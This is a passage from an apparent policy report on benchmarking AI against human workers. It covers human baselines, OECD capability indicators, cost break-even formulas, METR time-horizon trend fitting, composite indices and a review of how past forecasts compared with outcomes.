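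Better pay might encourage participants to put in more effort. The biologists who worked on *ABC-Bench* got $200 for each finished task and had up to five hours, so anyone who used all the time earned $40 an hour. A flat fee rewards speed. Adding a bonus for quality would be more like real work, where a careless translator can lose a client.

Evaluators also have to decide which tools people may use and enforce that decision. ABC-Bench's researchers banned AI assistance and enforced the ban by checking screenshots of participants' work and comparing their answers with those of AI models. *TasteVal* had a narrower ban. Its experts used the same AI coding agent as the systems they were compared with, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This isolates the choice of experiments, but it means the baseline is a person with AI help for part of the job.

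Familiarity with the task is harder to equalise. TasteVal's experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started. In *SciPredict*, experts answered the questions twice, the second time with background material, as the AI models had. But reading would not teach an outside translator the names that the manufacturer's staff have always used for each part of a pressure washer. An outsider is a fair baseline for a one-off job but a weak one for work that regular staff do. Outsiders also tend to be slower, so using them as the baseline tends to lengthen the human completion times in time-horizon studies.

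A government could borrow reporting rules from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, evaluators should state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the AI's. They should also justify using any statistic other than the average or the one used for the model. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point, such as scores from earlier models.

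### The OECD's ratings of 13 work tasks

In July 2022, the OECD first tried to compare AI with workers, without testing either, by asking 12 computer scientists whether AI could carry out 13 tasks from German and US certification exams. The tasks came from six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. Because they were exam tasks, the baseline was roughly the standard for entering the occupation, which is lower than the standard set by GDPval's experts, who had 14 years' experience.

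For each task, the experts rated their confidence that AI could do it from 0% to 100%. The average rating for a task ranged from 10% to 92%. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports "full consensus" on nine tasks, four that the experts judged AI could do and five that they judged it could not, but consensus required only seven of the 12 experts to agree. The experts also differed a great deal in their general optimism, with one averaging 30% across the tasks and another 73%.

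Much of the disagreement came from what the task descriptions left out. One task was to build a 3D computer model of an unspecified part, so the experts had to guess what the part was. Some imagined a general-purpose AI system and others a machine built for the job. They also made different assumptions about the workplace and the available robots. Some knew little about metalwork or cosmetology.

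Short descriptions may have made tasks look easier. The experts were 35% confident that AI could do a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confident that it could do a chemical hair treatment, which had a detailed one. Kalamova notes that the manicure might really be easier, since it involves less risk and requires less dexterity. An evaluator could test the effect of description length by giving half the experts a long description of each task and the other half a short one.

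In September 2022, the OECD asked the experts to rate abilities instead. It kept nine of the tasks and used the consultancy McKinsey's list of 18 abilities, such as logical reasoning and fine motor skills. Each ability had three levels. Experts rated the level AI had reached in each ability relevant to a task, and the level a person would need for that task. A task's score was the share of these abilities in which AI had reached at least the level a person would need.

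This made the comparison more explicit, but the experts found it confusing. They did not know what "human-level" meant on the scales, or whether AI had to be more accurate or just faster to count as better. Some also held people to a higher standard than AI on social tasks, because customers accept limitations in a machine that they would not accept in a person. Kalamova acknowledges another flaw in averaging abilities, which is that a system with nine of the ten abilities a nurse needs would score 90%, even though lacking the tenth might make it useless.

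The experts wanted concrete examples of each level, so the OECD turned to O*NET, which illustrates levels of ability with specific tasks. By then, the original ratings were becoming outdated, because the experts had given them before the launch of ChatGPT, which later overcame some of the language problems they had identified.

### Nine abilities and five levels

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a beta version. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for rating abilities instead of tasks. An economy has thousands of tasks, but they require relatively few basic abilities. A single task also often requires several abilities in which AI is progressing at different speeds.

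A core group of 30 specialists, mainly in computer science, psychology and assessment, developed nine scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts used test results where available and their own judgement otherwise. The table, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, gives the November 2024 ratings and the experts' reasoning.

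| Ability | Level | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Strong general knowledge, but poor analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots remember conversations but have limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Older, rule-based systems excel in narrow fields; language models are too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program, found surprising strategies |
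| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Models struggle to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Models generalise, but do not keep learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work in highly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots cannot reliably do multi-step tasks or work with people |

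No single AI system had all these abilities. The creativity rating came from AlphaZero, while language models were at level 2 on creativity. On problem solving, language models were only at level 1, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*. Comparing the combined profile with a whole job may therefore make AI look more capable than any available product.

The OECD planned to match the scales to O*NET. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrates this with a teacher who adapts lessons to students' different needs. The task needs level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. By the 2024 ratings, AI was two levels short in language and problem solving and three levels short in social interaction.

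In May 2026, the OECD published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which calculates such gaps for whole occupations. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the overall gap was 0.8 for office and administrative support, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social service. For billing clerks, it was at or near zero. These figures come from matching levels on scales, so they are weaker evidence than watching an AI system attempt a billing clerk's work.

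The OECD had promised to update the indicators in early 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was receiving comments that February, still described them as a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as a priority for the year. Updates are essential because the 2024 ratings left out most reasoning models and agents. Even with regular updates, five broad levels would make a poor trend line, because AI could improve for years within level 3 and then appear to jump when it reached level 4.

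### Are human abilities a stable yardstick?

The OECD argues that its framework will remain stable because human abilities are "relatively fixed over time". The underlying abilities do change slowly compared with AI, and a scale that runs up to human performance should last longer than a benchmark that AI masters within a year.

Measured human performance is much less stable. In the HumanVQA experiment, participants were about 9 percentage points less accurate when they saw an image for only 80 milliseconds than when they could look for as long as they liked, though their ability had not changed. Measured performance also depends on which people are chosen. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so if AI moved from level 3 to level 4 on two scales, it might have overtaken very different groups.

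Tools are a bigger problem for measuring work. The OECD mentions calculators and microscopes, which let people far exceed their natural limits. A bookkeeper's mental arithmetic may be no better than it was a century ago, but employers now expect bookkeepers to use a computer. Unaided ability is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing AI with the human mind, but it is a poor guide to whether an employer would still pay a person to do the work.

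### Calculating the expected cost

An employer may not care whether AI is better than a translator if it is good enough and cheaper. To find out, the employer can compare the price of human work with the expected cost of trying AI first:

expected cost = AI cost + review cost + chance of rejection × cost of human work

The manufacturer always pays for the AI translation and the review. If the reviewer rejects the translation, the manufacturer also pays a translator to start again. Suppose a human translation costs $420, the AI translation costs $5 and the review costs $60. If the reviewer rejects half the translations, the expected cost per manual is $65 + 0.5 × $420, or $275, which is $145 less than using a human translator from the start.

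| Chance of rejection | Expected cost | Compared with $420 for a translator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $107 | $313 cheaper |
| 50% | $275 | $145 cheaper |
| 80% | $401 | $19 cheaper |
| 90% | $443 | $23 more expensive |

The verdict flips when the expected cost equals the cost of human work:

break-even chance of rejection = 1 − (AI cost + review cost) ÷ cost of human work

The break-even rejection rate here is 1 − $65 ÷ $420, or about 85%, so an AI system that loses most comparisons with experts can still be worth trying. For this manufacturer, the most important point on a trend line would be where the rejection rate falls below 85%, long before AI matches a typical translator.

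The result depends heavily on the cost of review. If someone has to check every sentence against the original, at a cost of $300, the break-even rate falls to about 27%. If half the translations were rejected, the expected cost would be $515, and the manufacturer would save money by hiring a translator from the start. Tasks whose results are easy to check are therefore good candidates for early automation, even if AI often fails at them.

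The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every serious error. A fair comparison has to count the missed errors in both AI and human work. Suppose that a wrong safety warning costs the manufacturer $10,000, and that 2% of manuals go out with one when the manufacturer tries AI first. These errors raise the expected cost of trying AI first from $275 to $475, which is more than the $420 for human work. But if 1% of the human translators' manuals also contain such an error, the expected cost of human work rises to $520, and AI is cheaper again.

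A translator may be able to repair a rejected draft for $150 instead of starting again, which would reduce the original $275 to $140. However, some of the OECD's experts pointed out that a specialised system could be too expensive compared with human labour. If the manufacturer spent $50,000 setting one up, it would have to translate 345 manuals, saving $145 on each, to recover the money.

A public body can't know every employer's costs, but it could publish the share of answers that reviewers reject and how long reviews take, and let employers and forecasters add their own cost figures.

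### When the workers use AI too

The cost of human work and the quality of an average worker's output will both change as workers adopt AI. Bick and colleagues found that US workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. A random sample of workers doing their jobs as usual therefore includes both people who use AI and people who don't, in proportions that will change.

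In the invented example, translators who use AI average 84 points and those who don't average 74. The overall average was 75 when 10% of translators used AI, and it is 78 now that 40% do. An AI system that scored 76 would have beaten the average translator then but would lose now, even though the system has not got worse and no translator's Spanish has improved. If evaluators plotted AI's lead over typical workers, this change in the baseline would look like a decline in AI capability.

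Some researchers deliberately let participants use AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 participants could look things up with AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone to answer. This baseline is legitimate, but a reader who saw only the label "human" might assume the participants had worked unaided.

An evaluator building a trend line should freeze the baseline by keeping the human answers from a particular year, recording which tools people used, and having graders compare each new AI system's work with those same answers. A frozen baseline keeps changes in workers' tools out of the trend, but it becomes less relevant to employers every year. The evaluator has to measure workers again with their current tools to find out whether people still add something. When a new baseline replaces an old one, scoring the same AI systems against both would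 show how much of the change in scores came from the workers.

Unaided human work will probably become harder to collect. Bans on AI are difficult to enforce online, and translators who have used AI every day for years may be slower without it than they used to be. A government that expects to want an unaided baseline in 2030 would be wise to collect one now.

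## Fitting a trend line and reading off a future level

After grading several generations of AI systems, evaluators have a score and a release date for each one. To forecast from these, they must choose what to plot, then fit a line and extend it. Their choices at each step can move the predicted date for reaching a given score by months or years.

### Choosing what to plot

The horizontal axis usually shows each AI system's release date. The vertical axis can show the system's success rate, the length of task it can complete, or its score on an index that combines many tests.

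The evaluator also has to decide which systems to plot. If a company releases a cheap model in June that does worse than its best model from January, plotting both will flatten the line, even though the best available AI is no worse. For early warning, it therefore makes sense to plot only "frontier" systems, those at or near the top when they were released, and evaluators tend to do this. A government that wanted to know what small firms can afford could fit another line to systems below a certain price.

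### Why percentages need a transformation

Suppose the best AI system passed 50% of a set of bookkeeping tests in January 2025 and 75% in January 2026. A straight line through the two percentages reaches 100% in January 2027 and an impossible 125% a year later.

The usual solution is to fit the line to the log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. If p is the success rate, written as a fraction, the formula is:

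log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

To turn a predicted value back into a success rate, the evaluator reverses the formula:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

In the bookkeeping example, the log-odds rise by 1.1 a year, which is the same as tripling the odds.

| January | Odds of success | Log-odds | Success rate | Straight line through the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
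| 2026 | 3 to 1 | 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2027 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 100% |
| 2028 | 27 to 1 | 3.3 | 96% | 125% |

Converting the straight line back into percentages gives an S-shaped curve of the kind Mertens and colleagues fitted. The gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 15 and then 6, but the last gain still removes almost two-thirds of the remaining failures.

The transformation has some drawbacks. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to adjust it or leave it out. The transformation also greatly magnifies small differences near the top. On a 100-item test, going from 98 correct answers to 99 doubles the odds, as does going from 50 to 67. One lucky answer could therefore tilt the whole line, so scores near either end should get less weight. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 6% of the bookkeeping tests have a wrong answer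 key, even a competent system will score only about 94%, and the forecast of 96% for 2028 will fail however good AI becomes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A success rate depends on how hard the tests are, so 75% on one set can't be compared with 75% on another. METR avoids this problem by expressing an AI system's ability as an amount of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks drawn mainly from software engineering and AI research.

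The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The tasks ranged from picking out a certain type of file, which took a few seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one programmer takes 20 minutes and another takes 80, the length is 40 minutes, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

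Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark to match human performance.

Next, they fitted a logistic curve for each system, which relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of the system's horizon − log₂ of the task's length)

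Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, the slope. The fitting procedure finds the horizon and slope that best match the system's record of successes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose the best fit for some system is a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6.

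| Length of task | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

On the same curve, the system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks about 12 minutes long. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so anyone who quotes a time horizon should say which success rate it assumes.

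A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, and AI agents typically finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

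### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ of horizon = starting level + rate × release date

If the rate is in doublings per year, the doubling time in years is 1 ÷ rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 80% horizon it was 204 days, so the choice of success rate affected the line's level but hardly its slope. METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic trends, but the exponential fitted much better.

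To see how extrapolation works, suppose that three systems released six months apart have horizons of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The doubling time is six months. A forecaster who wants to know when the horizon will reach 40 hours, a typical working week, can use this formula:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ latest horizon)

The 40-hour target is 40 times the latest horizon, or about 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3). The horizon would therefore reach 40 hours about 32 months after the third system's release.

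An employer who needs 80% reliability would have to wait longer. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example with a slope of 0.6, it needs another 2.3 doublings to reach the same task length, for a total of about 46 months.

Real horizons never lie exactly on a line, so the forecaster should count from the fitted line instead of the latest point. If the third system's horizon had been 90 minutes, the best-fitting line would have a doubling time of about 4.6 months and would reach 40 hours in 22 months. That 50% increase in one measurement would bring the forecast forward by ten months. The forecast is so sensitive partly because three points are far too few, but trends that start in 2023 or 2024 are also fitted to only a few frontier systems.

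Kwa and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. When they used only the seven systems from 2024 and 2025, the date moved to around 2027. They warned that the range left out their biggest uncertainties, which were changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work.

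*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to a working day, week, month and year (2,000 hours). It gets a range of dates by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the AI systems. The range accounts for uncertainty from the choice of systems but not from METR's choice of tasks, so it is probably too narrow. The paper describes the dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

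### METR's later estimates and their ceiling

METR has revised its tests and its statistics several times since 2025. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which has 228 tasks, including more long ones than before. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. At the faster rate, the 5.3 doublings in the worked example would take 23 months instead of 29.

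| AI system | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

These estimates come from different versions of the method, so small differences between them mean little. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is especially uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the faster rate.

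The interval was so wide because the tests were almost saturated, meaning they could barely separate the top systems. To find a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that a system fails about half the time, and it acknowledged in January that even the new set had few tasks that the latest systems could not do. If a system passes 18 of 20 eight-hour tasks and its fitted curve has a slope of 0.6, extending the curve to 50% gives a horizon of about 101 hours. If it passes 17, the horizon is 59 hours, so a single task changes the estimate by 42 hours. Both estimates are also far longer than any of the tasks tested.

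Results near saturation also depend more on the analyst's choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out any system with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, which avoids the least reliable measurements but also removes the most recent evidence.

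On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. This gives a labour department reason to fit separate lines to different kinds of work, since a single line could hide a large gap between how well AI writes a payroll program and how well it decides whom to promote.

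### Why the slope is more reliable than the level

Many errors in a time horizon affect every AI system in the same way. If METR's programmers were unusually slow, all the tasks would seem longer than they are, and every system's horizon would be too high by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one system's horizon.

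*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would change the slope of the trend line.

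Forecasting when AI will reach a given level requires both the slope and the level of the trend line. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold difference in the level shifts the forecast date by about five months. The choice of human baseline can shift it far more. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. At the original trend's doubling time of 207 days, that gap equals 16 to 28 months of AI progress. A forecast that AI will do a week's work by 2028 could therefore be right if the week is a newcomer's, but more than a year too early if it is an experienced employee's.

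### When task length is a poor guide to difficulty

The time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this linear relationship with a flexible curve and refitted the model to the data for 26 AI systems, which improved predictions on held-out tasks.

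Task length predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could flatten or steepen again among longer tasks, where nobody yet has enough data to check.

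For a national evaluation, it is more worrying that task length may barely predict difficulty in ordinary work. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economic tasks, and that METR had a similar problem with tests of video understanding. If a system's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%, its horizon grows from one hour to about 1.6 hours with a slope of 0.6, but to about 17 hours with a slope of 0.1. A government that reported the second result as a 17-fold increase in AI's abilities would badly mislead people, because the success rate rose by the same 10 percentage points in both cases.

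One of Nguyen and Fithian's charts plots each system's chance of success, on a log-odds scale, against its release date for tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour. A better option for evaluators could be to draw similar lines for tasks grouped by occupation instead of length. The results would be less striking than a doubling time, but closer to what a labour department wants to know, such as how often AI can produce a usable set of accounts.

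### Putting old and new tests on one scale

When evaluators replace easy tests with harder ones, a composite index can keep the scores comparable by estimating how hard each test is. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks in this way. As Epoch AI explains, a system's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

log-odds of expected score = slope × (system's capability − benchmark's difficulty)

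This has the same form as METR's curve. The main difference is that Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the AI systems' own scores, while METR bases it on how long people take to complete each task.

In this invented example, three systems take two tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| System | Old test (difficulty 120) | New test (difficulty 150) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not taken | 130 |
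| B | 95% | 50% | 150 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 160 |

System A took only the old test and system C took only the new one, and they got the same score. System B took both tests, and its results show that the new one is 30 points harder, so system C must be 30 points more capable than system A. The real index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about exactly how capable it is.

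Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a system at 165 is not 10% better than GPT-5. To interpret a forecast, an evaluator can convert the index back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. If the best system went from 150 to 165 in a year, then using Epoch AI's published slopes, its expected score would rise from 59% to 83% on WeirdML, a test of machine learning problems, and from 72% to 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so the same progress brings its score close to the maximum.

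Epoch AI calculates the index without release dates, so any growth over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption that newer systems are better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach, uses the resulting trend to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations.

A composite index can last much longer than a single test, but it lacks a natural unit like METR's hours. Some forecasters convert the index into time horizons to get both advantages. This has some justification because Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon were highly correlated until METR's tests became saturated. But the conversion is least certain above METR's ceiling, where forecasters most want to use it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the converted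 80% horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observes in its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google's.

A public body could apply the formula to tests of paid work. It could then replace easy bookkeeping tests with harder ones and continue the same trend line, as long as some AI systems took both the old and new tests. It would probably need a separate index for each broad group of occupations, because a single index would not show whether AI was improving faster at accounting than at teaching.

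### How CAISI measures the gap between countries

CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, already uses a similar statistical model, but to compare countries rather than to forecast automation. CAISI (2026) estimated that the capabilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro were about eight months behind the frontier. Its chart used results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks in five domains and included trend lines for the most capable American and Chinese models.

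On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. If American models gain 300 points a year (an invented figure), a new Chinese model 200 points below the American trend line lags by eight months, because the line was at that model's level 200 ÷ 300 of a year ago. If American progress were twice as fast, the same gap would be a lag of only four months. The lag can therefore change because of either country's models.

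The estimated lag also depends on how the analyst fits the trend line. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 notes that regression estimates vary with the type of regression used and can hide breaks in the trend, so scaling01 reports one figure for the current gap and another based on the longer trend. CAISI could do the same with little extra work. It has continued to publish comparisons of Chinese and US models, including in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

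The eight-month lag is also an overall figure. Epoch AI suggests that developers with limited resources may concentrate on a few fields, such as coding, and neglect many others of economic value. If so, DeepSeek's model could be further behind in insurance or logistics than in programming. CAISI could check this by adding tests of work in such fields to its existing model, which would also start an economic trend line for the US government.

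### From general benchmarks to occupations

Writing new tests for every occupation is expensive, so some researchers try to infer progress in each occupation from existing benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, Gulati (2025) uses O*NET to link benchmarks of language, reasoning and vision to 52 human abilities, then combines the abilities into an index of each occupation's exposure to AI. Unlike most exposure ratings, the index can change whenever benchmark scores do, so Gulati proposes using it to track and forecast where pressure to automate will appear.

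Suppose that over a year, benchmark scores rise by 20 points for reading, 10 for reasoning and 0 for manual dexterity. Each occupation has a set of weights showing how much it depends on each ability. All the numbers in this simple example are invented.

| Occupation | Reading | Reasoning | Dexterity | Rise in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence clerk | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 points |
| Dental assistant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 points |

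The clerk's figure is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 15. This method covers every occupation with little effort and gives a plausible ranking, but it requires several assumptions beyond those behind an ordinary trend line.

The calculation assumes that the benchmark measures the ability as workers use it. A model may get better at multiple-choice questions about short passages without getting better at noticing what an angry customer has left out of a letter. The calculation also assumes that an ability is equally useful wherever O*NET lists it, so that progress in reasoning helps a clerk as much as a dental assistant. Finally, it averages abilities, a flaw it shares with the OECD's early ratings. The dental assistant's index rises by 6 points even though AI still can't hold a suction tube, and it would keep rising every year if reading scores did.

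Any problem with the benchmarks' scales also affects the forecast. A 10-point rise from 50% and a 10-point rise from 85% are very different on a log-odds scale, so it would be better to transform the scores before averaging them.

Evaluators could check these assumptions in occupations where they have direct tests. If the index for accountants rises quickly while success on real accounting tasks stays the same, they should not trust it for dental assistants either. Until there are enough of these comparisons, an index like Gulati's is more useful for choosing which occupations to test next than for predicting when AI will be able to do the work.

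### Dates or computing power?

A trend line of capability against date combines the effects of everything that makes AI better, including larger budgets, more computing power and improved algorithms. The alternative is to plot capability against the computing power used to train each system.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every time training compute quadruples, and compute quadruples every year, so the horizon doubles every year. If a chip shortage slowed compute growth to a doubling each year, the horizon would take two years to double. A trend line based on dates would still show a one-year doubling time until enough new systems came out to change its slope, while a forecaster who used compute could adjust the prediction as soon as chip orders fell. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute could slow the trend in time horizons, although better algorithms might partly make up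 for them.

But the data on training compute are poor. Epoch AI noted when discussing its index that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. These include many of the frontier systems that a government most needs to track. Release dates are public, so they are a much more practical choice for an outside evaluator.

Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same amount of compute each year, so the line itself moves. A forecaster can allow for this by using both variables:

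log₂ of horizon = starting level + a × log₂ of training compute + b × release date

Here, a measures the benefit of more compute and b the benefit of everything else that improves with time. Compute has risen over time, so many combinations of a and b fit past results almost equally well but can give very different forecasts if growth in compute slows. Including smaller models helps separate the two effects, because some use less compute than frontier systems released the same year.

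Training compute also leaves out the computing power a system uses while doing a task. An agent that works longer on a set of accounts may do better with no further training. Epoch AI says experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best from this extra compute, so each further improvement requires several times as much. It is not sure how far the gains continue. The fixed set-up for each test should therefore include a spending limit, or a company could move its system up the trend line by paying for more attempts.

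Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, estimating when AI will reach a given level would require a separate forecast of compute. A public body would do best to plot its main trend line against release dates and publish an alternative that assumes slower growth in compute. BLS could use that alternative in the conditional forecasts that the PREPARE Act would allow.

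## How far trend lines can be trusted

Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's trend line in March 2025, so its first months can now be checked. In April 2025, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. At their doubling time of 207 days, the best AI system ten months later would have a horizon of about five hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which the trend line would have reached around nine months later. But the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so five hours was only just below it.

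### Forecasts and outcomes

Bolder forecasts for 2025, by contrast, overestimated progress. The best known is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI speeds up its own development. LessWrong commenters compared it with events that summer in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%. Its steepest curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5's was probably about an hour in November, based on the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons.

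ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed another possibility that had seemed fairly plausible to him, a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The actual figure was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but without the very large jumps he had thought possible.

By January 2026, the risk was that forecasts based on trend lines would be too low. Cotra forecast that month that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few in case progress had sped up. After Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks, Cotra thought it implausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the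 horizon would exceed 100 hours.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, SWE-bench score | 85% by August 2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| AI 2027, 80% horizon | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | Probably about 1 hour | Too high |
| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario, 50% horizon | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| METR's original trend, 50% horizon | About 5 hours by February 2026 | About 12 hours | Too low |
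| Cotra, 50% horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Too low, by Cotra's own later judgement |

Forecasters who expected a sudden acceleration predicted it too early, while those who extended the long-run trend underestimated the pace of progress. The record is small and covers only software. It may also exaggerate the typical error, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that surprised them. The recurring competition in section 302 of the PREPARE Act would be a better test, since many forecasters would answer the same questions and the organisers would score every answer.

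A competition still needs tests that can settle its questions. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tests Cotra's forecast referred to, so nobody can say exactly how far off the forecast was.

### Britain's cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own trend line for how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the 50% time horizon on these tasks at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. The doubling time was roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so the true figure could well have been shorter. AISI cautioned against reading the report as a forecast.

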